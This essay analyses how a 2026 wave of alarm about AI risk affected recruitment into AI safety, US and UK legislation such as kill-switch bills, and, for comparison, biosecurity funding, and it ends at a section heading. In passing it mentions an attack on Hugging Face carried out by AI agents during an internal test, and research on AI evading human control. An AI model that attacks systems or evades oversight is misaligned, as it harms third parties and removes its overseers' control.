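The alarm of September 2026 came at a bad time for anyone who wanted to retrain. MATS had closed applications for its winter cohort on 6 September, a few days before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, so that cohort can't show any effect of his warning. Many other winter programmes had closed applications by October because they recruit only once or twice a year (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). Someone who decided in September to change career might not start until the middle of 2027, when the monthly number of headlines would probably be back to normal.

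One MATS programme, the longer residency, did take applications throughout the wave, with a window open from 25 August to 31 October. But it admits at most 30 people a year over three intakes, so even a large rise in applications would yield about ten researchers from that intake.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of 2023, wasn't accepting applications for its PhD fellowship that autumn because it was reassessing the programme, but its fund for online creators stayed open. A person alarmed by Coxon's thread could more easily get money from that institute to make videos about AI risk than to study it.

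Grants were the quickest way into the field. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and decides in 12 days on average. Coefficient Giving had handed its career-transition programme over to BlueDot only days before the thread. By 1 November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, excluding its separate grants for starting new projects. The average grant was about $7,200, so most must have been far too small to cover a year's salary.

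### What entrants say brought them in

The evidence on motives is anecdotal. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 18 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who were trying to enter the field. Their motives included fear of catastrophe, a desire to use their experience on something that mattered, and a sense of responsibility strengthened by parenthood or work with the technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

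Five interviewees described a wider movement of professionals into the field and gave two causes. Public discussion of AI risk was reaching people who had never belonged to the AI safety community, and job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for work. The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed. A policy adviser who reads about extinction in the same month as losing their job may honestly give the reading as their reason for moving, even though the job loss made the move possible.

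The sample also leans towards people who already followed the field, since most of them came forward after an earlier article in the same series. With eighteen people, all still looking for jobs, it can't show whether alarm recruits researchers. A fair test would be to ask everyone who starts a programme when they first considered the work and what prompted them, and to compare cohorts from before and after a wave of alarm.

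Alarm does little to bring newcomers into the field if employers don't recognise their experience. Five people on the hiring side described screening for values by asking about events attended and programmes completed, and whether applicants knew the right vocabulary. People mostly acquire this background and vocabulary in the effective-altruism and academic circles where the field began. A public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, commenting on the article, had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid for the work. The wider public discussion may therefore be attracting the applicants these employers are worst at judging.

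### Who leaves, and why

The job cuts at NIST, the American standards agency, are the most obvious case of a hostile government threatening safety jobs. In February 2025 journalists reported that the agency was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, many of them recent hires. Its AI Safety Institute was barely a year old and looked especially exposed. Far fewer people were dismissed in the end. The dismissals were part of a drive against recently hired staff across the federal government, so they are weak evidence of a backlash against AI safety in particular. The institute survived under a new name, and McAleese counted ten people there in September 2025. If the interviewees are right about job losses, the cuts may even have led some people to apply to safety organisations outside government.

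Stigma had appeared at NIST earlier, in March 2024, when VentureBeat reported that some employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the institute because of his links with effective altruism. He still got the job the next month, but a less eminent candidate might not have had the same support. Links with the movement can evidently hurt an applicant in Washington, even though they can help the same person at a safety non-profit. Cases like this can't show how many people the field's reputation has driven away, because people who never apply aren't counted.

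There is little sign that people already in the field are leaving in large numbers. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished its programme before 2026 work in AI safety or security, compared with the 80% it earlier reported for those who finished before 2025. The newest graduates have had the least time to find a job, which could explain the difference even if the backlash had no effect. If about 500 of the programme's 631 alumni finished before 2026, about 375 are still in the field, which is about a third of McAleese's total count for 2025.

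Researchers who leave AI companies often stay in the field. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Both complained that OpenAI took the danger too lightly, so their departures are not evidence that public hostility drives people out.

Some researchers have moved from research into persuasion. Jeffrey Ladish left a security job at Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI systems can evade human control, and founded the non-profit Palisade Research. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a couple of years later he decided there was plenty of such research and the field needed people who could explain it to the public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar move. In McAleese's lists, its technical research ends in 2024 with ten staff, and its advocacy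 begins the same year with five.

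## What does alarm change in law before attention moves on?

Alarm about AI has led governments to set up institutes, hold summits and collect promises from companies, but it has produced few binding laws. After the wave of alarm in 2023, an American executive order lasted less than fifteen months. The British government's institute survived under a new name, and California passed a modest law a year after its governor vetoed a more ambitious bill. In September 2026 members of Congress proposed measures ranging from safety audits to a ban on superintelligence, but Congress had passed none of them by the end of November.

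### How a policy window opens and closes

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why a legislature can ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. He drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, and described three "streams" that mostly run independently of one another:

- **Problems.** These are conditions that people think the government should do something about, often because of an accident or a bad statistic.
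- **Proposals.** Specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft ideas, criticise them and recombine them, sometimes for decades.
- **Politics.** Elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups decide what officials are willing to take up.

A policy window opens when a change in problems or politics gives advocates a chance to push a proposal they already have. Some windows are predictable, such as when a law is due for renewal, and others come without warning. A window may close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or because they try, fail and turn to something else. It may also close because the event drops out of the news, the people in office change, or no proposal is ready.

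A bill can pass while the window is open only if there is time to both draft and pass it. A bill that already exists needs almost no drafting, so Kingdon's account predicts that most measures passed during an alarm were drafted before it. This prediction is too easy to satisfy if any earlier idea counts, because almost every bill draws on one. A stricter test is whether a written proposal existed before the alarm.

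Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied disasters that open policy windows without warning. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event tended to matter more when organised specialists were already pressing for particular measures. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Even with old bills to work from, it took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, in August 1990.

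The alarm of spring 2023 did not follow a focusing event as Birkland defines one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits his definition much better.

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 because he had no new law to use. The order also told agencies across the government to write guidance on AI and appoint chief AI officers.

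Much of it predated the alarm. The standards agency NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, at Congress's request. The reporting requirement was one of the newer parts. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required regular reporting, but never finalized it.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted 448 days. The revocation ended the reporting requirement, the provision that dealt most directly with the danger people had been alarmed about, but some of the administrative measures stayed. In April 2025 Trump's budget office told agencies to keep their chief AI officers and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses of AI. NIST's framework also outlasted the order.

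### Summits and institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that week. The governments also commissioned the review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models.

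By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had moved away from safety. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the American nor the British government signed the closing statement. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. In June the Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summits' names changed too, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in India in 2026.

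After they were renamed, both institutes kept testing models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which had been central to their work from the start. The subjects the British government dropped were ones that critics of the 2023 alarm had wanted it to take more seriously. Labour kept the British institute after replacing the Conservatives, who had founded it, in July 2024, and the Trump administration kept the one founded under Biden.

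The institutes only loosely meet Kingdon's stricter test. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark published a proposal for governments to build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Neither institute needed a law of its own, so ministers could act quickly on an idea like that, and a later minister could close one without the legislature's approval.

### California's two attempts

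State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when public concern had already peaked. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts to advise him on what to do instead.

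Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It drops the earlier bill's requirements for a built-in shutdown and for audits.

Of the measures that followed the 2023 wave, SB 53 fits Kingdon's account best. Wiener kept the whistleblower protection from the vetoed bill and added recommendations from Newsom's experts. Several large companies had already published the kind of plan the law requires, as they had promised in Seoul. That made the law easier to pass but also meant that it changed less, although a company that quietly abandons its plan now risks a fine. Newsom signed it 28 months after the statement on extinction. Anyone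 who judged the effect of the 2023 alarm at the end of 2024, when the earlier bill had been vetoed and the executive order was about to be revoked, would have missed it.

### Nine days in September

Jacob Coxon posted his thread on 8 September 2026, and the House of Representatives was due to leave Washington on 17 September to campaign for the midterm elections, so *W* was nine days. Solender (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. The House had four sitting days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres.

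The table shows the main proposals. Most details of the House bills come from *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), and the terms of the Senate draft come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | First public | Main terms | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 23 July | Audits, transparency reports, limits on state rules | Not passed; Trahan outlined a revision |
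| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | 23 July | Companies must be able to shut systems down; government can order it | In committee |
| Senate draft | Negotiators from both parties | 10 September | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models, override of state AI laws | Talks stalled |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Mid-September | Shutdown mechanism under the companies' control | Blocked in the Senate |
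| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 23 September | Permanent ban, temporary pause, new federal department | Not passed |

The two House bills from July had the advantage Kingdon describes, because their sponsors had finished them before the alarm. The FRONTIER Act was older still. It grew out of a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June. Representative Lori Trahan said during the last week of the session, "We have legislative proposals ready." She said only the will to move them was missing, which in Kingdon's terms means she had a problem and a proposal but lacked the politics.

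Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill shows how advocates attach an existing solution to a new problem. He and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which is very little time to write a bill. The bill might not have applied to that attack. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers systems a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The agents' attack began during an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

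Parts of the bill also resemble two California bills, though Lieu's staff may not have taken them from there. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the $500 million revenue threshold appear in SB 53. The shutdown requirement and the $100 million threshold for computing costs appear in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Those ideas returned 22 months later in a bill with a Republican co-sponsor.

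The penalties would be heavier than anything in SB 53. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. If it defied an emergency order to slow or shut down that system, it would owe $20 million a day, more than fourteen times as much. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Bill Gates thinks shutdown is the wrong focus. He argued that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that lawmakers should require monitoring.

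### How the window closed

For a few days the Senate looked more promising. On 10 September Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a bill that might be introduced within a week. Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive, according to people who knew about the talks, whom LaCasse cites in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. This is the most direct evidence that Coxon's warning changed what legislators were working on. Cruz, for example, had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

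Some journalists reported a bill before one existed. On 12 September, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) described the three senators as sponsors of a new bill. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that a bill might not appear before the election.

On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. One objection does not show that most senators opposed the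 idea. But an ordinary vote needed floor time, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had found no timetable for a vote on any of the AI bills then pending.

Kennedy had expected little more. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. The same day, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signalled that he would not, according to Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*.

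Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar published their bill a week later, after the House had gone home. Of the five proposals, it asked for the largest change and had the least time to win support. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Congress that could not agree on much weaker rules.

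On 29 September, while the Senate talks were failing, Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text left open whether to write the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

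The accord can't have caused the stall, since Everett and Gold's story came out that morning, before the signing. But it may still have made the policy window harder to reopen. Kingdon thought windows often close because officials feel they have addressed a problem, and a reluctant senator could cite a signed document with outside auditors as evidence that this one has been addressed. Voluntary commitments don't always prevent further government action, though. Seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023, and Biden still signed his executive order three months later.

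By 1 October a Republican objection had also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate still passed two of his other, uncontroversial bills that week, one on health-care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, and their win had effects before the new Congress met. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. The original barred states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised version would keep state laws that protect people more and override only weaker ones. By late November she had not published the revised text.

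No AI safety law passed in the weeks after the election. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the kill-switch bill before the session ended, but it had been in the Homeland Security Committee since July. Bills that have not passed by early January lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Trump had said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

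Three months is too short to call the wave a failure. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months and SB 53 took 28. If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, historians will probably trace it to September 2026, and they may be right even though the headlines will have stopped long before.

The most likely early result is a committee. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had suggested one privately to Democratic leaders. Solender's sources thought the idea had a decent chance, although some members feared that it would take work from existing committees. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a version that covers both chambers. A committee can apparently win support even from lawmakers who don't share the alarm. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions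 usually damage the credibility of the people who make them, but supported the committee because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI.

### The Manchester Compact

In Britain the alarm affected foreign policy before domestic law. Two weeks after Coxon's thread, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would commit governments to keep humans able to intervene in AI systems, to report incidents and to have independent bodies check safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*).

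Prime Minister Burnham justified the plan by saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Incident reporting and independent checks were already familiar ideas, so the Compact's contents fit Kingdon's prediction. Its timing fits less easily, because the leaders meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, more than 14 months after the thread, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Few people are likely to remember Coxon by then, but a summit is a window with a fixed date, and officials will have to agree on some text whatever is in the news.

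The content of that text depends on governments that disagree. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia. The Trump administration refused to sign the much vaguer statement in Paris. An agreement that every G20 member accepts may add little to the Bletchley declaration, which was not binding either.

The plan also postpones a British law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government now wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Waiting could suit a minister who would rather avoid a fight with AI companies, but there is also a good reason to wait, since a law that binds only developers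 in Britain would miss most of the leading ones.

### Lasting institutions or easy reversals?

The AI institutes have lasted so far, which supports Downs's view that bodies created at the peak of attention persist. The 2023 wave also had less visible effects. House leaders set up a bipartisan task force on AI in February 2024, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. It finished its work that year, and by July 2026 the two men were sponsoring the main House bills. The task force gave them time to learn the subject and colleagues to work with, which is how Kingdon thought proposals become ready.

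The executive order supports the opposite view, that hurried or partisan action invites reversal. So does "After Enactment", a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell of US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. It found that programmes were in more danger when the partisan make-up of Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that created them. Similarly, House Democrats created another select committee, on energy and global warming, in 2007, and Republicans ended it in 2011.

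How quickly a measure was adopted seems to have mattered less than its form and who supported it. The British taskforce that became the institute was at least as hurried as the executive order, but it acquired staff, outside researchers who depended on its grants, and support from both main parties. The order's central requirement applied to a handful of companies and had few defenders once the president who issued it left office. Eric Patashnik reached a similar conclusion about American reforms in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). Airline deregulation lasted because companies rebuilt their businesses around it. The tax reform of 1986 created no comparable group of defenders, and Congress gradually undid much of it.

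SB 53 has not yet faced a hard political test in California, because Democrats have controlled the state government since it passed. The threat to it is federal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but the draft that senators wrote in September 2026, in response to a new alarm, would have overridden such laws. If it had passed, the second wave of alarm could have erased the main law that the first one produced. Whether that would have been a loss depends on the federal rules, since a national power to block unsafe models would be much stronger than a duty to publish plans. But Congress or a later president could weaken the national rules, and the state law would no longer be there to fall back on.

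## What happened to biosecurity after its alarms and false alarms?

Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous germs, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or are used as weapons. Funding for it usually falls after an outbreak, but not always to its previous level. Backlashes have ended particular programmes and careers, but until 2025 they had much less effect on government funding for the field as a whole.

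### Panic and neglect

People who work on epidemics call their cycle of attention "panic and neglect". The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness' *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), written for the World Bank, describes governments that spend heavily on a serious outbreak and stop paying for preparedness "when the news headlines move on". The group's chair, Peter Sands, said this happens because "the mark of success is that nothing happens". A minister who prevents an epidemic has nothing to show for the money, while other ministers have visible uses for it.

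The group wanted the International Monetary Fund to include epidemic risk in its reviews of national economies, and investors to consider it when lending to governments. Finance ministers would then have a reason to fund preparedness even when no outbreak was frightening the public. The World Bank had already created an insurance scheme for poor countries, which paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in 2020. The bank then dropped its plans for a successor.

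Downs expected programmes founded at the peak of his attention cycle to survive, while Sands's group, which described a cycle of "panic and neglect", expected funding to fall as news coverage declined. American spending after the anthrax letters mostly fits Downs's prediction, but research spending after outbreaks is mostly closer to what Sands's group expected.

### The anthrax money

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The first letters went out in the last two weeks of the 2001 fiscal year, so that year's budget shows spending before the alarm. Early counts put the civilian biodefence portion at around half a billion dollars.

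*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) found that federal biodefense funding was between $5.5 billion and $6 billion in every year from 2006 to 2013. This excludes Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines against biological weapons. At the height of concern, Congress had set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of BioShield purchases. Spending rose roughly tenfold and stayed at that level for at least eight years, although nobody repeated the attack.

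Total funding stayed flat between 2006 and 2013, but inflation reduced its value by about 13%. Programmes that dealt only with biological attacks shrank from $671 million to $517 million, a fall of 23%, while programmes that also had other uses, such as basic research on infectious disease, grew by 3%. By 2014 these broader programmes made up 88% of the proposed budget. Their other uses probably protected them, but the government might have paid for some of this "biodefence" work anyway.

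Funding for local preparedness fared worst. The 2014 budget proposed grants to state and local health departments 30% below their 2002 level, and cut hospital preparedness to 46% below its 2006 level. Sell and Watson also leave out money solely for pandemic influenza, which came in bursts. In 2009, for example, Congress provided more than $7 billion for it in one emergency bill.

The biosecurity institutions still exist, but they have fewer staff. In July 2026, the federal preparedness agency, ASPR, published a five-year budget for drugs, vaccines and stockpiles (ASPR 2026). *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller 2025) reports that the Trump administration was cutting the workforce of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, by a quarter.

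### Research after Ebola, Zika and COVID-19

Research money follows outbreaks much more closely. The best data come from G-FINDER, an annual survey of spending on new vaccines, drugs and tests. According to Policy Cures Research's *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020), the West African Ebola epidemic accounted for nearly all the growth in funding for research on emerging diseases from 2014 to 2016, and Ebola funding fell as the epidemic waned. Zika came next, followed by a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Total funding for emerging diseases still reached $886 million in 2018, the highest in the five years studied, partly because governments and foundations had created a standing fund for epidemic vaccines in 2017.

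The table adds figures from Devex's *The pipeline for pandemic products is bare*, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) and *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development* (Fleming, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

| Research on | Before the outbreak | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zika | $6 million (2015) | $243 million (2017) | Down 39% in 2024 alone |
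| Coronaviruses | $154 million in total | Over $14 billion (2020–22) | $1.5 billion for COVID-19 (2024) |
| Coronavirus vaccines, new grants | – | About $3.4 billion (2020) | $35 million (2025) |
| Mpox vaccines, new grants | – | $169 million (2023) | $32 million (2025) |

The two coronavirus rows differ mainly because they count money at different times. New vaccine grants fell by 99% in five years, while spending on COVID-19 research fell by only 18% in 2024 and was still far above any pre-pandemic level. Fleming and colleagues count a whole grant in the year it starts, so a five-year grant from 2020 adds nothing to 2024. G-FINDER counts money as funders pay it out, so it shows changes in funding later than new grants do. It also includes companies and products other than vaccines.

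According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 31% between 2022 and 2023 and by another 29% the next year, a total drop of about half. Research on H5N1 bird flu received only $50 million in 2024, although the virus was infecting American poultry and dairy cattle. That is about what SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, received before COVID-19. But funding for general methods that could work against an unknown disease grew by 21% in 2024, and spending on three of the priority diseases, including Rift Valley fever, rose after steep cuts the year before.

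The cuts of 2025 came from opposition that the vaccine programme's success had created, rather than from fading interest. In August BARDA, the American agency that develops emergency drugs and vaccines, ended 22 projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. The health secretary who announced this, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for years. The projects were listed as worth $500 million, though that was probably the most the contracts could have cost.

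Budgets were also falling for reasons unrelated to pandemics, so public forgetting of COVID-19 does not explain the whole decline. Health aid to poorer countries fell from $80.3 billion in 2021 to $38.4 billion in 2025, and the cuts also reduced funding for malaria and tuberculosis (Euronews, 2025). Britain cut foreign aid to pay for defence.

### The pandemic that never came

The American swine flu programme of 1976 is the classic false alarm. In January many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught respiratory illnesses. One of them refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died in early February. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory identified swine flu in him and three others. *The Swine Flu Affair*, by Neustadt and Fineberg, is the fullest account. The next health secretary commissioned it to learn from the episode.

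Specialists had reasons to worry about four cases. They believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, and that nobody under 50 had antibodies from an earlier infection. One leading expert also thought, based on three dates, that pandemics came every eleven years.

In March the CDC's director, David Sencer, urged his superiors to approve vaccination for the whole country. His memo set a two-week deadline for deciding both whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject everyone. Only the first decision was urgent, because manufacturers had to buy eggs to grow the vaccine in. Sencer also refused to estimate the probability of a pandemic. Without an estimate, officials could always tell President Ford that a pandemic remained possible, so he had no basis for changing course as the months passed without another outbreak.

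Congress provided $135 million. Then insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the programme stalled until Congress moved the liability to the government. Neustadt and Fineberg doubt that the liability bill would have passed without a mysterious outbreak of pneumonia among war veterans in Philadelphia that summer. The outbreak turned out to be Legionnaires' disease, which is unrelated to influenza.

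Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the pandemic never arrived. Vaccinated people seemed to be about eleven times as likely as others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

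The damage to trust was uneven. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, though they admitted that nobody had good information. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress remembered the programme as a "fiasco" or a "disaster". The new administration replaced Sencer in February 1977. In the book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine.

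Officials recovered some trust quickly. Within weeks of the swine flu programme's suspension, another strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked outside experts at a public meeting whether to release it. Television crews filmed the meeting, against his original wishes, and he released the vaccine for people at high risk. The *New York Times*, which had attacked the programme, approved. For the following winter the government again left flu vaccine to private companies, but by early 1978 it was proposing a federal programme to protect vulnerable people against a new strain, the Russian flu.

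Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government could have prepared for a pandemic with much less damage to its reputation. It could have made and stored the vaccine, and announced that injections would start if a second outbreak reached a given size. They also wanted officials to state at the outset what evidence would change their minds. One of Sencer's advisers had asked him this, and he hadn't answered.

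### The pandemic that seemed too mild

In the spring of 2009 a different swine flu, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States and spread to more than 30 countries within weeks. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June, according to the National Academies' *The Domestic and International Impacts of the 2009-H1N1 Influenza A Pandemic*. When the WHO had counted only 231 deaths, *The First Swine Flu Epidemic*, a History News Network commentary, said the public already thought health authorities had overreacted. In 2009 the WHO's journal also published *Swine flu of 1976*, an interview with Fineberg about the lessons of the earlier programme.

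The main attack came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, accused drug companies of promoting a "faked" pandemic, and the Council's parliamentary assembly held a hearing in January 2010. That June it adopted a report by Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, who accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people needlessly. Flynn also objected that the WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret. The *British Medical Journal* reported the same month that some experts who had helped write earlier WHO influenza guidance had taken fees from companies that sold flu drugs and vaccines.

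An independent committee chaired by Fineberg had already begun to review the WHO's conduct that April. In 2011 it reported finding no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the secrecy and warned that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic. A year later, a team led by Fatimah Dawood of the CDC estimated that H1N1 had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, some fifteen times the number confirmed by laboratories. Most of those who died were under 65. The pandemic was real, though much milder than officials had feared, and this evidence of its size came after the ridicule.

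In France, comedians spent years mocking the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for ordering 94 million doses of vaccine for about 64 million people. She had expected each person to need two doses, but one was enough, and fewer than one in ten people got vaccinated. The government cancelled 50 million of the doses in January 2010.

In the spring of 2020 French nurses ran short of masks, and many commentators decided that Bachelot had been right. They argued that the mockery of her had frightened her successors out of stockpiling. The size of the stockpile seems to support this. In 2010 the state had about a billion surgical masks and 600 million FFP2 respirators, which filter the air better. When COVID-19 arrived, it had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no FFP2s. Hospitals and other carers needed some 24 million masks a week, so the stock would last about five weeks.

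The timing supports this account better for the respirators than for the surgical masks. Between 2011 and 2013 the government changed its policy so that employers, including hospitals, had to buy their own FFP2 respirators, and it let the national stock expire. A 2015 Senate report found that the value of the whole emergency stockpile had dropped from €992 million to €472 million in four years. Memories of 2009 may have made these savings easier, but the state was also short of money after the financial crisis, and experts had advised that most people didn't need an FFP2.

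The state still had 754 million surgical masks at the end of 2017, seven years after the mockery began. Tests in 2018 showed that most were too old to meet current standards. Officials had hundreds of millions of them destroyed and ordered only about 100 million new ones, although an expert group had estimated that a severe pandemic would require a billion. The Senate's inquiry into COVID-19 blamed the shortage mostly on these decisions. The National Assembly's inquiry described a longer decline, including the 2016 merger of the specialised stockpile agency into a larger body. The backlash of 2010 was at most a background cause, and nobody has produced a document showing that an official declined to buy masks for fear of ridicule.

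### When the researchers became the danger

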